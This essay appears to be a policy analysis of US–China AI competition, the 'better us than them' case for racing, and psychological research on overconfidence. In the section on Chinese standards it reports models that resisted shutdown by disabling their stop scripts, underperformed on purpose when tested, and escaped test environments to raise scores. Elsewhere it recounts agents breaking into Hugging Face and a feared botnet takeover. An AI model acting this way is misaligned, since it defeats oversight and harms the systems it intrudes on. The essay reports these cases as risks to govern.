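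China's policy on AI agents, issued in May 2026, addresses the problem more directly. It names "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by their agents. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, the head of the research group Concordia AI, says would be the first in the world. This suggests that regulators don't think existing controls are enough.

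Chinese sources also point to the openness of their models. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run, inspect and modify, which makes independent testing easier. But the parameters are a vast collection of numbers, and access to them is not enough to explain why a model acts as it does. Anyone who can modify a model can also remove its safeguards.

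Others are calm because they think Chinese AI is not yet advanced enough to be dangerous. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese models were advanced enough to pose the risks that Americans debate. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* quotes him as saying that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. If others reason as he did, they would treat being behind as a reason to go faster, and developers would learn whether they can control advanced systems only after building them.

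Chan likewise writes that Chinese policymakers seem to think AI is still a long way from improving itself so quickly that humans lose control of the process. American companies think this may happen soon. Chinese companies are working on self-improving AI too, but they have less computing power and also believe that moment is far off. Another commentator writes in The Wire China that most influential policy advisers in China doubt that AI with human-level general ability is imminent. Officials who think this way see little present risk, which is different from trusting Chinese engineers to handle it. Their view is a mild form of the denial described earlier, and it should weaken as Chinese models improve.

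China may soon match today's American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six or seven months behind the United States, and that the gap would be about twice as long if Chinese companies could not build on American progress. The Global Times boasts of an even smaller gap, citing a Stanford index in which the best American models outperform the best Chinese ones by only 2.7 per cent. If that figure is a fair measure, being behind should give Chinese developers little comfort about the danger.

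Being behind can also lead companies to leave the hardest problems to others. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who studies China, told the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Chinese laboratories believe American ones are working on alignment and security and that they can "piggyback on that work". Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a major AI conference in Shanghai, reports that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as compliance with rules rather than as a research priority of their own. Chorzempa describes confidence in American scientists, the opposite of national confidence, but it could still lead a Chinese company to do as little about alignment as it would if it trusted its own scientists.

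Several people told the Asia Society that American limits on computing power could undermine safety in China. They may be right, since safety testing also requires computing power. But Chinese developers can also use this argument to blame Washington for their own inadequate safety work.

Ambition also influences how Chinese officials see the danger. Sheehan reports that Chinese policy advisers often repeat a party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

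### What Chinese authorities concede

On 14 September, the day of the "fearmongering" remark, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which raises some of the same concerns as Amodei. The committee wrote it with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice from the official news agency Xinhua. In the preface, the committee warns that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating trend" as models learn to improve themselves. It calls for vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction might exceed what humans can foresee and control.

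The committee had been moving toward this view for two years. In 2024 it wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. In 2025 it added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first. Singer and colleagues call that 2025 edition a comprehensive account of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. In the new edition, the committee writes that AI has already begun to show self-improvement.

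The people who write China's technical standards worry about alignment, whether or not the country's leaders do. Their committee, TC260, also describes recent failures in which some models refused to shut down and altered or disabled the script that would have stopped them. Others recognised that they were being tested and hid what they had done or performed worse on purpose. Others broke out of their test environments and into real systems to raise their scores. The committee names no country or company here. It says such behaviour makes it harder to keep AI controllable and to trust safety tests, and it lists inadequate alignment during training among the reasons safeguards fail.

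The committee is also more candid about open models than the state media were in July. It writes that outsiders cannot easily audit the safeguards of closed models, but that users can remove those of open models, and developers cannot repair every copy once a model is in circulation. The committee does accuse "certain countries" of using export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software, but it treats that as a supply risk, separate from loss of control.

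The framework has limits as evidence. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, said in a television interview, reposted by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that it is guidance and not binding law, though regulators can use it as a yardstick. The committee published it in English as well as Chinese, and The Korea Times thinks the committee was clearly aiming at Western readers. The text still describes promoting AI innovation as the "first priority". But the government revises its list of risks every year and includes instructions for its own developers, which it would hardly need to do if it wanted only to impress foreigners.

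Xi's statements are more authoritative but less detailed. In October 2023 he introduced a Global AI Governance Initiative that called for AI always to remain under human control, and he said much the same to Trump in September 2026. Sheehan warns that such phrases can be ambiguous. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security. For years, when party leaders called for AI to be "controllable", the context suggested that they meant China should control the technology without depending on other countries. Guo used that older formula on 15 September when he promised AI that was "safe, reliable and controllable". His separate remark about AI getting out of control is harder to interpret that way, and so is Xi's reference in July to loss of control.

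Scientists have been more explicit. In 2021 Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory and has lectured the party's top leaders on AI, co-wrote a paper on machines that improve themselves until they far surpass humans. He and his colleagues wrote that without sufficient countermeasures, the default result would "inevitably be catastrophic". At a Shanghai conference three years later, he described human-level general AI as a distant possibility. His example supports Chan's account, because it shows that a Chinese expert can take the danger very seriously and still see no hurry.

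Tse told Reuters that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently. His organisation, Concordia AI, works on AI safety in Beijing and Singapore, so he knows the Chinese experts well, though he probably hears most from those who share his concerns. Some Chinese developers also admit problems in their own field. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, co-wrote a recent paper that calls the behaviour of AI agents "untrustworthy".

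### The two countries compared

Officials in both countries spend more time on what the rival might do with AI than on whether the rival can control it. Bessent fears Chinese cyberattacks and a Chinese lead, while Chen fears American cyberattacks and the Foreign Ministry objects to American efforts to stay ahead. Some people in each country also call the other country careless. In the United States, Drexel and Kelley argued this at length and also criticised American companies. In China, the accusation appears largely in headlines and hashtags about one incident.

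Xi, the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration have all publicly named loss of control over AI as a risk. Trump has dismissed warnings about it, although his administration's AI plan is more cautious. But no top Chinese political or business leader talks as Altman did in 2015, when he wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Chan finds that this fear is not central to Chinese policy or technology culture.

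American and Chinese officials also give different reasons for calm. The Americans point to their lead in AI and the Chinese to their regulations, while Xu suggests that China may be too far behind to face the worst risks yet. Regulation could protect a country better than being ahead or behind if the tests covered loss of control. China's plans for agents go further on loss of control than anything the Trump administration has proposed in the statements discussed above.

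Chinese executives and officials have much less freedom than Americans to say that their own country's AI laboratories are unsafe. The American politician Ted Lieu has openly criticised how his country's AI industry is run, and the heads of American companies have publicly asked for a slowdown. If few Chinese executives or officials voice such concerns, that is weaker evidence of confidence than the same silence would be in the United States.

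## Does "better us than them" justify building first?

The American executives who called for a slowdown in September 2026 run companies that build the most capable AI models. Several have defended building them with the "better us than them" argument, which holds that someone will build dangerous AI anyway, so it is safer if we, the more careful party, build it first. Anyone who accepts this argument can take the danger seriously and still hurry to build. American developers used it against each other before they used it against China.

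### From Google to China

In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, then a leading AI laboratory. That December, Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. The email became public years later, when Musk sued OpenAI.

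Altman soon pointed to a foreign rival as well. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 he told American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI with human-level ability across most tasks.) One official concluded that the story was "just being used as a sales pitch".

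Some OpenAI researchers thought the company was moving too fast and left to found Anthropic. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that much of the most important safety research requires access to the most capable models, so a developer that cares about safety has to build them. This is a reason to be near the front of AI development, but not necessarily first. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board, started xAI, also in 2023, as an alternative to OpenAI and Google.

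By 2024 the argument was about countries. In July, Altman wrote in the Washington Post that either the United States and its allies or authoritarian governments would shape AI, and that there was no third option. Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, from the same year, described an "entente strategy", which he credited to a draft from the RAND Corporation. Allied democracies would build up AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to advanced chips. They would then offer a share of AI's economic benefits to authoritarian countries that became liberal democracies, and confront those that did not with a superior military.

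### How companies took the race to Washington

Companies have found the American fear of Chinese AI useful, though they did not create it on their own. Transformer dates the fear to 2017, when China's government announced its goal of leading in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to senators about a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting work on facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon, told a House subcommittee that China was far outspending the United States on AI. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan and cited the rivalry in support of every proposal,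 including looser copyright rules for training data.

Anthropic and Nvidia both use the rivalry with China to argue for the chip policy that suits their own business. Anthropic argues for chip controls. Its co-founder Jack Clark (2025) told a House committee that without strong controls, AI infrastructure construction could move overseas, as solar panel and battery production had, and he thanked its members for trying to keep advanced chips out of China. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls export controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

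Their self-interest does not make the story false. Transformer grants that some people who tell it have legitimate concerns, and its evidence that lobbying changed policy is largely circumstantial, based on money and on people who moved between companies and government. Its evidence of harm to cooperation is stronger. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out in July 2025. At a meeting there, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

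Most of this lobbying was about what would happen if China won, rather than whose engineers were more careful. A lobbyist could make all these arguments without believing that American companies had their systems under control.

### Amodei's plea for a slower pace

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes the comparison between engineers explicit. Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because, he writes, it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is his alarm at the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

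His plan has three steps. First, frontier developers would give outside evaluators the same access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* says he sets out four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. He also wants to make it harder for China to catch up. To do this, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* says, he proposes restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on another model's answers).

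These measures follow from a limit Amodei puts on the slowdown. He argues that American companies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party could pull ahead. He says those projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and that even if they avoided those risks, they would be able to dominate democracies militarily. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises the passage.

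The remark about alignment is as clear a statement of national confidence as any senior American figure has made, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. Amodei also writes that similar but less severe incidents than OpenAI's have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He wants every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own. If American companies were carefully preventing the risks, they would not need to slow down.

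Bauschard sees a different contradiction. He says Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but assumes that the same systems would remain obedient tools of the Chinese state. That is not quite fair, since the passage covers both cases. But Amodei's military argument does not depend on Chinese carelessness. He could withdraw the claim about alignment and still want the chip controls, because he would still fear a Chinese system that worked as intended.

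In November, Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he rejects one version of the "better us than them" argument. He says Anthropic's strategy is to set an example that other companies feel pressure to follow, rather than to finish a safe system before a careless rival finishes a dangerous one. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and he says those companies then take more interest in that practice. He still applies the argument to rivalry between countries, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

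Chinese writers can make the same argument with the countries reversed. Lu's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* analyses an article from Beijing Cultural Review, an influential platform for Chinese liberal intellectuals, that contrasts an AI industry dominated by American monopolies with a socialist, open-source alternative. The editor of the newsletter that carried her analysis thought some of the comparisons were too crude. The article compares economic systems, which is different from claiming that Chinese engineers have better control of their models. But if both countries believed they were the more careful one, at least one would be wrong, and both would have the same reason to race.

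### Four claims the argument needs

Whoever the two parties are, the argument needs four claims to be true:

1. Someone will build dangerous AI whatever we do.
2. We are more likely than they are to keep it under control.
3. Our taking part does not speed them up.
4. If we get ahead, we will spend the lead on safety.

**Will someone build it anyway?** In an earlier essay, Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would continue even if every company in democracies stopped. By September he was asking those companies to slow down. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, joined Altman and Musk in backing him the same day, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). Endorsing an essay doesn't commit a company to slowing down, but the pace of AI development now looks more like a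 choice than it did in 2015, at least among American companies.

Whether China would carry on alone is harder to judge. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, calls the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. His co-author points out in Transformer that China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI and that its government has not pooled the country's computing power, as a serious state project would require. The Chinese developer Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Yet the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba all say they want to build AGI, and a government that is relaxed about AGI today might change its mind if AGI came within reach. The evidence is compatible with China building AGI eventually, but it gives much less support to the belief that China would do so soon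 if American companies paused, which is the only belief that would justify haste.

The record of AI companies' founders is a reason to discount a country's claim that it is the safer party to build AI. Altman once thought OpenAI was the safer party, Anthropic's founders thought they were when they left OpenAI, and Musk started his own company because he trusted neither OpenAI nor Google. Only one company can be the safest, so most of these founders misjudged either their own company or someone else's.

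Even the safer party may be unable to control the AI it builds. Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race, objected to the entente strategy in 2024, arguing that nobody knew how to control the AI it aimed to build first. He thought the winner would only be the first to lose control. Amodei replies in his sequel that the risk depends on how people build AI and that the right choices can make it very small. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", in a post that Mok reproduces. Hubinger also put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10 per cent, which Mok stresses is a personal guess. His statement about the missing plan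 is stronger evidence, because he is in a position to know and had no obvious reason to understate his own team's progress.

Amodei writes that a leading company can pull others towards better practices more strongly, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic says it delayed releasing its first Claude model in 2022 partly to avoid that effect. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that Anthropic's strategy leads other companies to copy its speed along with its safety practices. He thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's practices fall far short of what is needed. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can set an example from second place.

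The leading country speeds up its rival by showing what is possible and by giving it models to learn from. If Chinese companies would be twice as far behind without American progress, American developers have helped to create the pressure they cite as a reason to hurry. Restrictions on distillation could reduce this help, but they would not change what the rival fears. Katzke and Futerman argue that the prospect of a decisive advantage makes the race seem worth winning but also makes it dangerous, because a state that expects its rival to gain such an advantage has a reason to strike first. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

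**Will the leader use its lead for safety?** A country with a rival close behind has little time for precautions, so a longer lead could help. Amodei made this argument to ChinaTalk in February 2025, saying he could warn against races and still support export controls because his worry was about two equally matched countries. In May 2026 Anthropic urged American policymakers to secure a "commanding lead" by 2028.

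The American lead may be too short for what Amodei wants from it. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. If China is only six or seven months behind, American companies could not wait that long without being overtaken. Even if they doubled the gap by cutting Chinese companies off from American progress, they would have only a little over a year. To slow down for two years, they would need China to slow down too.

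Some precautions would use up little of the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. If that is roughly right, governments could require these precautions now, without waiting for a lead or an agreement.

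It is also uncertain whether a company would choose to use its lead this way. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. He grants that Amodei's concern is sincere but does not want the industry to regulate itself. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month after three years there and at OpenAI, accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Amodei answers that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. By November, outside evaluators had begun work at the company.

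The government may also want the lead for a different purpose. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic fell out with the Department of Defense, which demanded full military access to its models. Chinese commentators quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* think the company brought this on itself by telling Washington that AI was vital to national security. They enjoyed the dispute, but they have a point, because a company that persuades its government to treat AI as a strategic weapon cannot count on deciding how the government uses it.

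### What racing costs, in numbers

Even if all four claims hold well enough for a government to consider racing, it must still compare racing with trying to reach an agreement first. Its confidence in its own developers affects the result of that comparison. The numbers in this example are invented.

The chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent if the rival builds the system first, and 2 per cent if both sides agree on a slowdown and it holds. If we race from the start, we have a 70 per cent chance of building first. If we try to coordinate and fail, we lose some ground and that chance drops to 60 per cent.

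If a government puts the risk from its own system at 15 per cent, the total risk if it races is 0.70 × 15 plus 0.30 × 40, or 22.5 per cent. If it tries to coordinate and fails, the total is 0.60 × 15 plus 0.40 × 40, or 25 per cent. Compared with racing, a failed attempt raises the risk by 2.5 points, while a successful one lowers it by 20.5. The attempt is worth making if its chance of success exceeds 2.5 ÷ (2.5 + 20.5), about 11 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for a government that puts its own risk at only 2 per cent.

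| | Own risk 15% | Own risk 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Race from the start | 22.5% | 13.4% |
| Try to coordinate and fail | 25% | 17.2% |
| Slowdown holds | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of success that justifies trying | about 11% | 25% |

Confidence more than doubles the chance of success that a government needs before it will try to cooperate. If the true risk is 15 per cent, the government believes it is 2 per cent, and an attempt at cooperation would have a 20 per cent chance of working, the government will race. It will then face a 22.5 per cent risk of catastrophe, compared with 20.4 per cent if it had tried to cooperate. The mistake adds about two percentage points to the risk, which is a great deal if catastrophe means human extinction.

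Even the confident government should try to cooperate if the chance of success is one in three. It is deterred mainly by the ground it expects to lose if the attempt fails. If failure left it with a 65 per cent chance of building first, instead of 60, the minimum chance of success needed to justify trying would drop from 25 per cent to about 14. So a confident government has little reason to refuse talks that let its laboratories keep working.

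It also has a strong reason to care how safe the rival's system is. Of its 13.4 points of risk from racing, 12 come from the chance that the rival wins. Removing all the risk from its own system would lower the total by only 1.4 points, while halving the risk from the rival's would lower it by 6. On these numbers, even a government that completely trusted its own developers should want to teach the rival everything it knew about control, as long as that didn't also help the rival build faster.

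The New Indian Express makes a related criticism of Amodei's essay, that it gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. The newspaper cites a mathematical model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's scenarios, the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to overtake it. According to the newspaper, the way out is for the country behind to take more seriously the harm a catastrophe would do, which cutting its chip supply does not achieve, though evidence about accidents might.

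All of this assumes that the government considers a catastrophe much worse than losing. If it thought Chinese dominance just as bad, as the United States does in Katzke and Futerman's hypothetical example, a safer China would not reassure it, because a Chinese system under firm control would be as unwelcome as one that had escaped. Amodei's military argument gives some support to this view. A government persuaded by it might refuse to share what it knows about control even if it had little trust in its own laboratories.

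## Are people and governments prone to overrate their own side?

People tend to overrate their own performance at hard tasks, and they are usually too sure of their judgements. In the largest study of national security officials, they were about as overconfident as the public. The evidence that people also rank their own side above a rival is more mixed, because on hard tasks they often rank it below. Hardly any of this research concerns AI. The findings suggest that national confidence is an ordinary human mistake, but they can't show that a particular government is making it.

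### Hard tasks and easy ones

Moore and Healy gave 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each: six easy, six medium and six hard. After each quiz, before seeing the answers, the students estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. They earned more money for more accurate estimates.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
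| Average score | 8.86 | 5.92 | 0.71 |
| Average guess at own score | 8.64 | 5.93 | 1.50 |
| Error about own score | −0.22 | +0.01 | +0.79 |
| Error about own standing against others | +0.48 | +0.04 | −1.36 |

On the hard quizzes, the students thought they had scored about twice as well as they had, but they placed themselves too low against others. On the easy ones, they underestimated their scores and placed themselves too high.

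Moore and Healy explain this without assuming vanity. A student expects some score *m* before the quiz, then forms an impression *y* of how she did. Her best guess is a weighted average, *wm* + (1 − *w*)*y*, and the less she trusts her impression, the more weight she puts on *m*. Suppose she expected 5 and, after a hard quiz, has the correct impression that she scored 1. If *w* is a quarter, she guesses 2. She knows less about other people, so she gives *m* more weight when guessing their scores. If *w* is a half and her impression is again 1, she guesses that they scored 3. If everyone actually scored 1, she has overrated her own score and also wrongly concluded that she did worse than the others. Apparent overconfidence can come from fairly sensible reasoning with poor information.

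If aligning advanced AI is as hard as many researchers fear, this theory predicts that each country will overrate its own chance of success but wrongly expect its rival to do better. The objection holds only if each country overrates its own chance and wrongly expects its rival to do worse.

The prediction could fail because officials may not see alignment as hard. Today's chatbots mostly do what their users ask, so an official who judges by everyday use might think her country is doing well at an easy task, and people rank themselves too highly on easy tasks. Moore and Healy cite research on motorists which found that beginners think they drive worse than average, while experienced drivers think they drive better. Officials in a country whose companies have run popular AI products for years may feel like experienced drivers, although the country's experience is with systems much weaker than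 the ones that worry researchers. Unlike the students, officials may also expect their rivals to do worse from the start.

Officials may instead think of loss of control as a rare accident. People tend to overestimate rare dangers while believing that they are safer than others. Chinese respondents in one study overestimated their chance of catching SARS but thought they were at less risk than their peers, and Americans made the same two mistakes about terrorist attacks. An official who thought about AI this way would consider the rival more dangerous, as the objection says, but she would also overestimate the danger from her own laboratories, which would give her a reason to want precautions at home.

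Some of the best-known evidence of overplacement, the tendency to rate oneself too highly relative to others, is weaker than it looks. Kahneman and Renshon's *Hawkish Biases* (2009) cites a survey in which 94 per cent of university professors thought they taught better than the average at their institution. The paper calls this a statistical impossibility, but most people can be above average if a few are very bad. As Moore and Healy note, most people cannot be above the median, the middle of the ranking.

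Other critics suspect that experimenters create overconfidence by choosing tricky questions. Overconfidence does shrink when researchers draw questions at random from a familiar field, partly because the sample then includes easy ones. This is a good reason to doubt that people are overconfident about everything, but it is less reassuring about AI alignment, which is unfamiliar and difficult.

Overconfidence also does not seem to be a fixed trait. Li (2024) compared people's confidence at forecasting baseball, solving visual puzzles and guessing weights, and found that overestimation and overplacement were not stable across tasks. A president who overrates his chances in an election or a trade dispute may still judge his country's laboratories accurately.

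### Confidence in war and competition

Kahneman, a psychologist, and Renshon, a political scientist, describe a wargame that Dominic Johnson and colleagues ran in 2006. The players, who came from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, each led an imaginary country and ranked themselves against the others before starting. In each of six rounds they could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing. They were generally too optimistic, and those who attacked without provocation were especially likely to be overconfident, though this second result was statistically significant only for men.

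The experiment links confidence to aggression but does not prove that one causes the other, since aggressive people may also be boastful. Competition also does not always make people overrate themselves. Moore and Healy report a study in which the average student gave himself a 6 per cent chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native vegetation of the Amazon. The wargame players may have been more hopeful because they thought they understood war.

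Kahneman and Renshon also draw on Johnson's book *Overconfidence and War* (2004) for the idea that wars generally occur when each side thinks it will probably win, or at least when the two sides' estimates of their chances add up to more than 100 per cent. Only one side can win, so at least one estimate must be too high. But if the United States and China each put their chance of keeping control of AI at 90 per cent, both could be right, so an outsider could not detect an error by adding the two figures.

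Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, a paper that Nature published in 2011, offer an explanation of why such a costly mistake persists. Two rivals want a prize worth *r*. If only one claims it, he gets it for nothing. If both claim it, they fight, each pays a cost *c*, and the stronger one takes the prize. Each rival misjudges the other's strength by an amount *ε*, upwards or downwards with equal chance, and each adds *k* to his own strength, so that *k* is above zero for the overconfident. A rival claims the prize if he thinks he is the stronger. His expected gain is

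*p*<sub>W</sub>(*r* − *c*) + *p*<sub>L</sub>(−*c*) + *p*<sub>O</sub>*r*,

where the three probabilities are those of winning a fight, losing a fight and taking an unclaimed prize.

Overconfidence gets a contestant into fights he loses, but it also lets him take prizes that a stronger, more cautious rival doesn't contest. In Johnson and Fowler's model, only overconfident contestants survive when the prize is worth more than one and a half times the cost of a fight. When it is worth less than a third of the cost, underconfidence does better. In between, overconfident and underconfident contestants can coexist, and accurate ones survive only if errors about the rival are small. The most successful bias also grows with uncertainty, so they expect overconfidence to be especially common in international relations and with new technologies.

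Their model does not show that overconfidence about controlling AI is beneficial. In the model, a contestant who claims the prize unopposed suffers no harm, whereas a country that builds a dangerous system alone risks losing control of it, and the country that held back may suffer too. The model also concerns strength relative to a rival, but a country could be far ahead of its rival and still unable to control its own system. And the model needs many contests for the more successful habit to win out, while there might be no more contests after the first serious loss of control. If the harm from a catastrophe would far outweigh the value of the prize, the model itself suggests that caution would do better.

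Johnson and Fowler can explain how leaders might have become overconfident. They think overconfidence spreads among people, companies and states by imitation as well as by natural selection, and that it can outlast the conditions that made it useful. Ethical Systems' *Can Geopolitical Decision-Making Benefit from a Little Bias?* describes a later book in which Johnson argues that biases can be useful in international politics, including moderate overconfidence in the right setting. The contestants in Johnson's model sincerely believe they are stronger than they are. An official who privately doubts American or Chinese developers but praises them in public to gain an advantage is bluffing, and would learn nothing new from evidence that his country's developers had failed.

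### The feeling of control

The illusion of control is an exaggerated belief that outcomes depend on one's own actions. In one experiment that Kahneman and Renshon describe, people pressed a button to try to make a particular colour appear on a screen. A computer was choosing the colours, but the participants thought they had substantial influence over the result. People are also more willing to bet on dice they roll themselves. Stress, which is common in a crisis, makes people prefer strategies that make them feel in control, even when those strategies work worse.

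According to Moore and Healy, however, people tend to overestimate their control when they have little and underestimate it when they have a lot. Whether AI developers overestimate their control therefore depends on how much they really have, which is the matter in dispute.

A developer who takes a model's good behaviour as proof that training gave it the intended goals may be making a mistake similar to that of the people who pressed the button. The comparison is imperfect, because training certainly changes a model and the button did nothing.

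Kahneman and Renshon say that in a competition this illusion makes each side think the result depends mostly on its own actions. That supports only part of the objection. A government under the illusion would trust its own laboratories too much, but it would also pay too little attention to what the rival's laboratories might do, so the illusion does not explain why it would fear the rival's carelessness.

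### Character and circumstances

People may overrate their own side partly because of how they explain bad behaviour. In a 1967 experiment, Jones and Harris gave people short essays for or against Fidel Castro and asked what the writers really thought of him. Some readers learned that the writers had chosen their side, and others that it had been assigned. Both groups concluded that the writers mostly believed what they had written. Psychologists call this the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character and overlooking the pressure on them.

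People who dislike a rival tend to explain its behavior in ways that confirm their dislike. When Daniel Heradstveit interviewed political activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria, they attributed an adversary's hostile acts to its character but its friendly acts to circumstances. An American official with this habit would take an accident in a Chinese AI laboratory as proof that China is reckless, and a new Chinese safety rule as something the Communist Party had to do for show. He might call a similar American accident bad luck. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts do something similar with their own forecasts, taking full credit for the good ones and explaining away the failures.

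In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that leaders tend to see a rival's behaviour as more centralised and planned than it is. He also argued that they tend to credit their own influence when the rival does what they want, and blame the rival's intentions when it hurts them.

If Jervis is right, attribution bias may make leaders fear a rival's malice more often than its carelessness. A leader who assumes that everything a rival does is planned would interpret the escape of a Chinese or American model as an attack. This fits what officials in both countries have said, since they mostly accuse each other of misusing AI that works. Fear of malice still hinders cooperation. Kahneman and Renshon describe another bias, reactive devaluation, which leads people to value a proposal less because an adversary made it. Washington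 could undervalue even a sound Chinese plan for testing models, and Beijing could do the same with an American plan.

Kahneman and Renshon concede that nobody can prove that a bias caused a particular decision, and that suspicion is sometimes correct. They say that in 1930s Europe, for example, more politicians should have blamed Hitler's character for his actions and fewer should have excused them as a response to the Treaty of Versailles. A critic in the magazine American Heritage finds it hard to tell whether history supports Kahneman and Renshon, because the political scientists who assemble long series of historical data tend to overlook how hard the data are to compare. But the critic thinks the particular examples they cite can still be checked.

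### How sure officials are

Students and wargame players may not be representative of people who assess threats for a living. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partners, all attending one of four military education programmes. Each estimated how likely 30 to 40 statements were to be true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that the officials considered 90 per cent likely were true 57 per cent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About two-thirds of them would have scored better by answering "50 per cent" to everything. They were roughly as overconfident as 775 members of the public who took the same survey.

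Friedman also found that officials were too ready to believe whatever possibility the question mentioned. He asked some how likely it was that the terrorist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The two groups' average answers should add up to 100 per cent. Across 280 questions of this kind, they added up to 110 per cent.

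The wording of a question could itself produce some national confidence. Suppose a government asks its analysts how likely American developers are to keep control of their systems, and how likely Chinese developers are to lose control of theirs. The analysts may overestimate both probabilities. If the government instead asked how likely each country's developers were to lose control, any such error would affect both answers in the same direction.

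Friedman found that officials were too sure of their answers, but his study does not show that they overrated their own side, because he asked them about the world and not about their own country's abilities. They answered quickly, and he says their answers reflect intuition more than real decisions. He also says it is impossible to know whether the results apply to countries such as China, which send no officials to these programmes.

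Studies of real intelligence work are less consistent. By Friedman's account, 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were too cautious. American intelligence estimates on the spread of nuclear weapons were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. Warnings can also help officials. Friedman's participants who spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups did significantly better than those who had not, though he did not test whether the improvement lasted. Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War*, however, describes the record of attempts to train people out of such biases as intermittent.

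### Whom the public trusts

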